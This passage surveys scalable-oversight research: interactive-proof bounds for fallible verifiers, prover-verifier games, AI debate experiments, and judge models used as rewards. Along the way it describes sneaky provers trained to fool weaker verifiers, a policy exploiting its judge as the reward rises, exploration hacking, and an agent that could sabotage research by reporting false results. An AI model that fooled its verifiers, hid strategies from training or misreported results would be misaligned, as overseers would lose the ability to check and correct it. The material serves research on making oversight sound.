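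Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time, about half are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise concludes about training data that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

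Provers in a debate can also select the questions that reach the verifier. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, considers human judges who are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If $\varepsilon$ is measured on the questions people normally face, this bound offers little protection, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that the judges mostly get wrong. The post suggests letting one debater, Bob, overrule the human on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, so that his opponent, Alice, wins only if her argument holds up despite that many errors. This requires knowing the right distribution of questions. A reader comments that Bob could use all his overrides on the few questions that bear on Alice's claim, which would make even true claims hard to defend.

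### Why repetition stops helping

If an exact verifier passes a false claim at most half the time in each of 20 independent rounds, its error is near one in a million. Now suppose a verifier does equally well on 98% of false claims but always misses the other 2%. After $k$ rounds, its average error is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 2^{-k}.$$

Twenty rounds reduce the average error over false claims to 2.0001%, and more rounds can't reduce it below 2%. The error is 1 on the false claims that the verifier always misses, so the soundness error, which is the worst case over all false claims, is also 1. A cheating prover who can choose which claim to defend will choose one that the verifier always misses.

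The mistake to avoid is raising an average to a power. This verifier's average error in a single round is 51%, and $0.51^{20}$ is about 1.4 in a million, roughly 14,000 times too small. The correct quantity is the average of each claim's own error raised to the power $k$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^k\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}[e]\right)^k.$$

With two or more rounds, the two sides are equal only if the verifier is equally likely to err on every claim. Running the verifier several times on each test case can expose the difference. In their code-checking experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day recorded the share of test programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten runs.

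Using different judges instead of repeated rounds does not solve the problem, because language models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, although each was right 91–93% of the time.

Extra votes can even increase the number of wrong answers that pass. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges on a set of mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of them. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a wrong answer that more than half the judges accept is more likely to pass a majority vote than a single call. Correct answers also passed more often, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But on a set of hard science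 questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

### True claims that fail

If the verifier makes no mistakes, an honest prover wins every round of the graph game, so adding rounds never causes the verifier to reject a true claim. A fallible verifier may reject an honest answer, and each added round increases the chance of this. If it wrongly rejects an honest answer 2% of the time, independently in each round, it accepts a true claim after 20 rounds with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

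The verifier could allow one failed round, which would raise that figure to 94%. But a false claim with a 50% chance of passing each round would then be accepted about once in 50,000 reviews instead of once in a million. A true claim that the verifier misjudges every time would still be rejected.

### Bounds for a fallible reviewer

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what a verifier can guarantee when it makes mistakes of this kind. A person reviews a fixed claim by questioning a language model, for example the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Each round $m$ has three numbers:

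- $q_m$, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly
- $c_m$, the lowest probability that the reviewer carries it out correctly
- $a_m$, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim fails if the reviewer carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error. In the worst case, every check that the reviewer bungles passes. The probability of a pass is therefore at most

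$$\bar q_m = 1 - c_m(1 - q_m).$$

The review keeps an evidence value $M$, which starts at 1.

1. The reviewer picks a check, and the model supplies the details it requires.
2. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim.
3. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies $M$ by $1/\bar q_m$.
4. The reviewer accepts once $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chosen error level, and rejects if the budget of $T$ rounds runs out first.

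The soundness theorem states that for every false claim and every prover strategy,

$$\Pr\left[M_m \ge \tfrac{1}{\delta} \text{ for some } m \le T\right] \le \delta.$$

When the claim is false, each round multiplies $M$ by $1/\bar q_m$ with probability at most $\bar q_m$ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so its expected value never rises. $M$ then behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, and Ville's inequality gives the same limit for $M$ when $\delta = 0.05$. The theorem is "anytime-valid" because it limits the chance of reaching the threshold at any point in the review, not just at the end.

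The rounds need not be independent, and the reviewer may choose each question based on earlier answers. But the bounds $q_m$ and $c_m$ must hold after every possible conversation and against every prover. The verifier that always misses the same 2% of false claims has no such bound below 1, so its passed checks provide no evidence.

For a true claim and an honest model, suppose $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold. The completeness theorem then gives

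$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \ge \prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m.$$

Every factor is at most 1, so the guarantee weakens with each round. The soundness target sets the minimum number of rounds, and the completeness target sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim passes a correct check at most 20% of the time. The reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, the review must have between 2 and 11 rounds. If the reviewer's total effort is fixed, extra rounds also leave less effort for each check.

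Sometimes no number of checks can guarantee both a low chance of accepting a false claim and a high chance of accepting a true one. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, and a conflict may break only one of them, so a random check exposes it with probability 1/100. If the reviewer is 90% reliable, reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% requires 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is $0.9^{332}$, less than one in a trillion. If the reviewer checks a random requirement only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on the conversation, the required number of checks rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no proven chance of exposing a conflict.

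### A check with a proven bound

Freivalds' test, from 1977, checks a claim that two square tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, multiply to give a third, $C$.

1. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to make a random list $t$ of zeros and ones.
2. It computes $Bt$, then $A(Bt)$, and separately $Ct$.
3. It passes the claim if $A(Bt) = Ct$.

Suppose a prover makes one mistake in

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

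where the 5 should be a 4. With $t = (1, 1)$, the verifier gets $A(Bt) = (5, 11)$ and $Ct = (5, 12)$, and rejects. It catches the mistake whenever the second coin gives a 1, which is half the time.

The same bound holds for every wrong $C$. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is not zero. If every other coin is fixed, switching the coin for column $k$ from 0 to 1 changes entry $j$ of $Dt$ by $D_{jk}$, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two results. The false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, provided the prover fixes $C$ before the verifier tosses the coins. For matrices with 1,000 rows, five tests take about 15 million multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion.

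Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for a human reviewer with 20-row matrices and the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Direct multiplication exposes every error when done correctly, but they assume that the reviewer does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a false claim could pass 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds tests would accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Four tests would miss the target for false claims, and six would miss the target for true ones.

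The 1/2 comes from algebra, but the reliability figures are assumptions. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed here, it would meet both targets too. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out these checks. The bound $c_m$ must also cover a prover that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the reviewer.

### A check without one

Now suppose a model judges whether an essay's argument is sound, and on test essays it approves only 2% of the unsound ones. This doesn't justify setting $\bar q = 0.02$ and concluding that two approvals multiply the evidence by 2,500, because the model may approve some unsound essays every time, and a writer with access to the model can search for one. Nothing in the task guarantees that every unsound essay has a chance of failing, whereas the coin tosses guarantee this for every wrong matrix.

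Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bounds their theorems need. Those bounds must come from the structure of the task, such as a random draw from a complete list of requirements or a proof assistant's exact check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) also warns that soundness and completeness do not automatically hold when the verifier is a fixed language model. The framework requires claims that are definitely true or false, so it does not cover some essays.

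More test data can supply a worst-case bound only under strong conditions. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training for low average error also gives nearly the lowest possible worst-case error if the problem meets two conditions. The worst error on the training data must be close to the worst error on any input, and the verifier with the lowest average error on those data must also have nearly the lowest worst error on them. They note that these conditions "do not always hold". The first condition is hard to believe for essays, since a sample of ordinary essays may contain none that a prover would write to fool the model. Their alternative is to add an adversary to the training that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. This can be more efficient than learning from a fixed set of examples, but it requires an adversary that can produce any possible input.

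## Training provers and verifiers together

In the protocols described so far, a person decides which questions the verifier asks and how it judges the answers. For many tasks, such as checking code against a loosely worded specification, nobody knows how to write such a protocol. In a prover-verifier game, a prover network and a verifier network instead learn one by playing against each other. If training goes well, the verifier learns a checking method that a dishonest prover can't get around.

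Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the idea with a very simple exchange. The prover sees a claim and sends one message. The verifier sees the claim and the message, and gives a probability $p$ that the claim is true. Training tries to reduce each player's loss:

$$\text{verifier's loss} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the claim is true} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it is false} \end{cases} \qquad \text{prover's loss} = -\log p.$$

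Training rewards the verifier for judging claims correctly and the prover for getting every claim accepted, so their objectives conflict only when a claim is false.

### The order of play

A player's strategy is its set of weights, which determines how it responds to every claim. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the claim. They asked whether each version's equilibria are good proof protocols. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing the other will make the best possible reply.

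If the verifier sees the claim before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always accept" or "always reject", whichever is right for that claim, and learn nothing about checking proofs.

If the prover leads, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the claims are true and the verifier can't tell which without help. The verifier's best reply to each message is the correct probability $p$ that the claim is true, and these probabilities average 1/2 whatever the prover does. If the messages carry no information, $p$ is always 1/2 and the prover's average loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If they move $p$ to 0.9 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, the average loss rises to about 1.20, because lowering $p$ to 0.1 adds more loss than raising it to 0.9 removes. Anil and colleagues call this collapse "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation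 that nobody can tell what is true.

If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the claim comes later, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Because the verifier has committed to accepting only good proofs, the prover can gain only by supplying them. The definition of soundness also fixes the verifier before the prover chooses how to cheat.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, every good protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can start using a protocol alone. Anil and colleagues still trained their networks towards Nash equilibria, because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium often take a lot of computation, and then tested whether the result was good.

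One of their tasks used 10-by-10 images of red and blue pixels, each containing a single plus sign. The prover argued that the plus was blue, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

To test the verifier, Anil and colleagues froze its weights and kept training the prover, then separately optimized messages to make the verifier accept them. The verifier accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimized messages. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in both tests. The paper's tables label these figures precision, but they must be the share of false claims rejected, because precision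 can't be zero when every true claim is accepted. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

### Protocols and their classes

Hammond and Adam-Day generalized the game to several provers and verifiers who exchange messages over many rounds. Their framework covers both earlier designs and new ones, and they matched each design to a complexity class.

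| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Class |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | One from the prover | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2, competing | One, from either prover | MA |
| Debate | 2, competing | Many | PSPACE |
| Single-prover dialogue (nip) | 1 | Many, in both directions | PSPACE |
| Two-prover dialogue (mnip) | 2, separated | Many, in both directions | NEXP |

They also describe zero-knowledge versions of both dialogues, which stay in the same complexity classes. These versions add a second verifier that tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a simulator that tries to produce the same conversations without the prover.

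The classes are defined for ideal players. They describe what the best provers could prove to a polynomial-time verifier under each set of rules, not what a pair of networks will learn.

### When an equilibrium is a proof

The original game is limited to NP because Anil and colleagues assume that a deterministic verifier with no errors exists. Hammond and Adam-Day show that if the verifier can make random choices and a small soundness error is allowed, a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof. A proof is valid here if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1.

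A valid proof protocol need not be an equilibrium of the game. The definition of a valid proof doesn't restrict what the honest prover does with false claims, but the game rewards the prover for getting them accepted. In the paper's counterexample, a prover following a valid protocol gets one false claim accepted with probability 3/8. It could raise this to 5/8 by changing its message, so the protocol is not an equilibrium.

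Minimizing the game's average loss does not guarantee a valid proof, because common claims can outweigh rare ones. Suppose a verifier chooses at random among three rules. Rule 1 accepts only a rare true claim. Rules 2 and 3 accept a common true claim, but each also accepts a different false one. If the verifier uses Rule 1 40% of the time and Rules 2 and 3 30% of the time each, every true claim passes at least 40% of the time and every false claim at most 30%, which is a valid proof. But if the common claim makes up 97% of the training data and the other three claims make up 1% each, the verifier minimizes average loss by using Rule 1 only about 1% of the time. The rare true claim then passes about 1% of the time, and each false claim about 49% of the time.

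Hammond and Adam-Day's single-prover dialogue replaces average losses with worst-case ones. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the verifier's highest error on any true claim and $\varepsilon_s$ its highest error on any false claim, given the prover it faces. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}^V = \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s, \qquad \mathcal{L}^P = \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_s.$$

The prover's objective is still to have every claim accepted, but rare claims now count as much as common ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the problem has a valid proof, a pair of strategies is a valid proof exactly when it is an approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

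The theorem defines an approximate equilibrium loosely. It sets the verifier's tolerance at 1 minus the verifier's best achievable loss, so an equilibrium counts as approximate if the two errors add up to less than 1. If the best achievable total is 0.1, a verifier with a total of 0.9 still qualifies. The theorem turns the search for a proof into a search for an equilibrium, which Hammond and Adam-Day call "far from straightforward".

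### Two provers as one player

They prove the same result for two separated provers, using a correlated equilibrium instead. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize independently, but separated provers may share random bits, and honest ones may need to. For example, if a formula has two satisfying assignments and each prover picks one by tossing its own coin, they will answer from different assignments half the time, which a shared coin prevents.

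The equilibrium must also rule out joint cheating. Suppose a verifier accepts a false claim only when both provers give the same wrong code word. If neither prover is giving it, neither can gain by switching to it alone, so the game looks stable, but together they could fool the verifier every time. Since the provers have the same loss, Hammond and Adam-Day treat their combined strategy as that of a single player. The verifier must then withstand every pair of strategies, as multi-prover soundness requires.

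### What training leaves open

These theorems concern equilibria that training may never reach. Gradient-based training usually finds local equilibria at best, where neither player can improve by changing its strategy slightly, although a very different strategy might do better. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that approximates having the verifier move first by letting the prover learn faster. It converges only locally and requires calculations with the prover's second derivatives that are impractical for a large network.

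Training also minimizes average loss on a finite set of examples, while the theorems use the worst loss on any input. As the previous section explained, low average loss is enough if the training data include inputs nearly as bad as any, and if the strategy with the lowest average loss also has nearly the lowest worst loss on those data. Hammond and Adam-Day give a case that satisfies both conditions, in which similar inputs have similar losses and inputs almost as bad as the worst one are not too rare. One can then divide the inputs into small patches and collect enough examples to have one in every patch. With a million equally likely patches, about 18 million random examples give a 99% chance of covering them all.

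This picture doesn't fit computer programs well. In Hammond and Adam-Day's data, the median change that turned a working program into a faulty one was seven characters long. A verifier may be right about one version and wrong about the other, so the patches would have to be tiny, and there would be far too many to cover.

### Graphs and code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on two tasks. In the first, the claim was that two small graphs are isomorphic, the reverse of the claim in the earlier graph game. On its own, the verifier's network was too shallow to tell many of the pairs apart. The single-prover dialogue made the verifier nearly perfect on the true claims, but debate, the two-prover dialogue and the original game did not improve its performance.

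They attribute the single prover's advantage to a simple strategy. The verifier picks a random point in one graph, and the prover has to name a matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the original game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. In theory, two separated provers can prove everything that one can, since the verifier could ignore the second, but in this experiment the extra prover only made a good protocol harder to find.

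The second task was to check whether Python programs met their specifications. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with two human solutions each, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of the two. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, they fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had received a reward.

Every protocol was more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The single-prover and two-prover dialogues gained the most, around 11%. The share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten runs is a measure closer to worst-case error. This share was much lower for most protocols than for the verifier trained alone, and it was lowest for the two-prover dialogue.

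The size of the gain depends partly on the training method. Because the models learned only from conversations where the verifier had guessed correctly, a verifier that initially rejected most programs learned to reject even more. This happened both with the lone verifier and in debate, where one prover argues for rejection and needs to allege only one bug. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the correct answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Part of the 11% gain therefore reflects a poorly trained baseline. For every protocol, the new method also reduced the share of programs that the verifier always misjudged, especially in debate.

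Counting only programs misjudged ten times out of ten is still a lenient test, because a program that fools the verifier 90% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of not being counted. The test also used only the provers that training had produced, whereas soundness must hold for every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the current method should not be taken as a guarantee of safety, and that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

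### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In the Merlin–Arthur classifier, the message is a piece of the input. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted to ensure that the features a classifier shows as its reasons carry information about its answer. Arthur, the verifier, has to name the class of an image from one feature or answer "don't know". The feature comes either from Merlin, who wants the right answer, or from Morgana, who wants a wrong one, and Arthur doesn't know which.

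Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat. Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature indicates the class. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky in a boat picture, so that he answers "island". To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to stop relying on the code, and Merlin has to show him the boat.

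Suppose that, with Merlin's strategy, some Arthur fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images, even against the best Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's features then completely determine the class on some set containing at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the images.

The exception for the remaining images is important. In one example from the paper, the first class has six images with one fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. The second class has six images with one piece of fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, which fails on two of the 14 images. Yet every fish and every piece of fruit appears once in each class, so across all 14 images, you can't infer the class from a single feature. You can do so only if you exclude the two six-item images.

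Nobody can compute the best Morgana for realistic images, so a second theorem relies on error rates measured on test data. It needs assumptions about how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin and how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. Soundness here is also an average over images, so it doesn't limit the error on the hardest one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach by having the provers choose from encoded concepts, and also states that searching exhaustively for the best Morgana is not feasible on high-dimensional data.

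### Solutions that a smaller model can check

As Zhang and colleagues observe, prover-verifier games have mainly been used to make a model's answers easier for a weaker verifier to check. The best-known example is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A single prover played two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, for convincing but incorrect ones. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

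Their theorem again links a verifier-led equilibrium to completeness and soundness, but it assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Language models can represent only some of those functions, and nothing guarantees that training finds the equilibrium. In practice, a reward that essentially met the theorem's conditions also worked worse than one that broke them by penalizing all solutions with below-average scores, including correct ones.

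Training went well when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, but it was unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against finished verifiers. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of attack they tried beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still beat a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round four. These results show that cheating became harder, but more training steps or a different method might still succeed.

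The training also helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became faster and more accurate as the game went on. But they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, contractors became slower and less accurate because its solutions were increasingly hard to follow.

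The prover's clearer solutions were less often correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this tax by splitting the prover in two, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

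A solver based on Llama 2 was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated versions of its solutions were right on 56.9%. These figures had to be close because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

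### Convergence and exploration

Anyone relying on a trained system has to argue that training came close enough to the equilibrium. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this requirement explicit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest and continues training it after deployment.

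The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Because some errors are acceptable, the argument doesn't need a bound on every answer. But the first part still requires training to converge, so that the agent plays close to the best strategy, because the theorems guarantee honesty only at or near the equilibrium.

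Convergence in turn depends on exploration. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If a model produces a winning honest argument once in a million debates, a run of 100,000 debates has less than a 10% chance of including it. A capable model could also deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore make their case conditional on exploration guarantees, which remain an open research problem.

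To check for convergence, Anil and colleagues froze one player and trained the other for longer. If the second player improves a lot, the game had not converged. If it doesn't improve, the players may be near an equilibrium, or the extra training may not have explored the strategies that would win.

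## How learned verifiers perform in tests

Many learned verifiers never train alongside a prover. A developer may ask an existing language model to grade another model's answers, or ask people to decide after hearing both sides. Most tests of such judges measure average accuracy over a set of questions. Some measure accuracy only on the answers the judge accepts. In a few, researchers train or select a prover to persuade the judge and track how the judge's accuracy changes. These tests come closest to testing soundness, but even they cover only the provers that someone tried, on a limited set of questions, so they don't put an upper limit on the soundness error.

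### When the judge lacks information

In most early debate experiments, the judge could not see all the evidence. The usual test was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. For comparison, researchers used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

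Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and that more persuasive debaters made them more accurate still. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges in consultancy agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that this comparison was flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and trained debaters by having them play against themselves. Debate was still the only protocol in which stronger models significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

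Part of this benefit may come from the debaters finding the decisive passage, which is easier than helping someone judge a difficult argument. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate was not significantly better on those tasks than asking the weak judge for the answer directly.

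### When the judge sees everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that lacks ability rather than information. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline omitted the critic. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection.

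Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages one score for recognizing correct solutions and another for recognizing incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
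| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the changes in the other two were not statistically significant. In the three that improved, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique.

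In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge* adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight alone and still benefited, so that minimum cannot be the share of problems the judge solves alone.

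Very weak judges may do better with a consensus than with a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and presented the judge with a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges gained 6.3% on average compared with debate, while two stronger groups lost 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of experts, and a consensus gives the judge little help if both make the same mistake.

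### Human judges

A useful debate should correct people's wrong opinions without undermining their right ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. After consultancy, accuracy fell most among people who began with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

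In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. They designed the experiment so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so their only advantage was greater knowledge and skill.

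Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, a significant improvement (p = 0.028). After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate percentages appear to correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a 50% chance of guessing correctly, 92 people would get at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but the evidence that it left them more accurate than guessing is weaker.

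Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question that the debate had not covered. They describe the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% as a transfer of the benefit, but it was not statistically significant. Weighted voting among several people gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less. When not instructed to adopt a particular belief beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar judges, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels, the opposite was true.

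All these experiments measure the judges' average accuracy against debaters that had not trained against them. A high score does not show that a judge would make a safe training signal.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

If a judge's verdict serves as the reward, training favours whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues measured this effect in the mathematics experiment in which a critic delayed the fall in accuracy. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

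$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The judge accepts $TP$ correct and $FP$ wrong solutions, and it rejects $TN$ wrong and $FN$ correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.725 and the MCC is 0.77. Now suppose that after more training the model still solves 700 problems, but the judge now accepts 80% of the wrong solutions. The MCC falls to 0.23, but the reward rises to 0.905, so someone tracking only the reward would think the model had improved.

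Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the model's accuracy eventually fell too. This happened even though each reward was the mean of eight separate verdicts from the judge. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit this judge sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the model's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further, to the point where accuracy nearly matched that with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help the stronger judge. Both a stronger judge and more argument delayed the exploitation, but neither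 prevented it.

The critic had to keep training along with the model. In preliminary experiments, a frozen critic worked no better than no critic. Two methods without a critic did worse than the ordinary baseline. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared pairs of solutions. When the model had to write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

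In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic, and it became good at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a lie, but this critic had trouble convincing the judge of the truth even though it could learn to recognize it.

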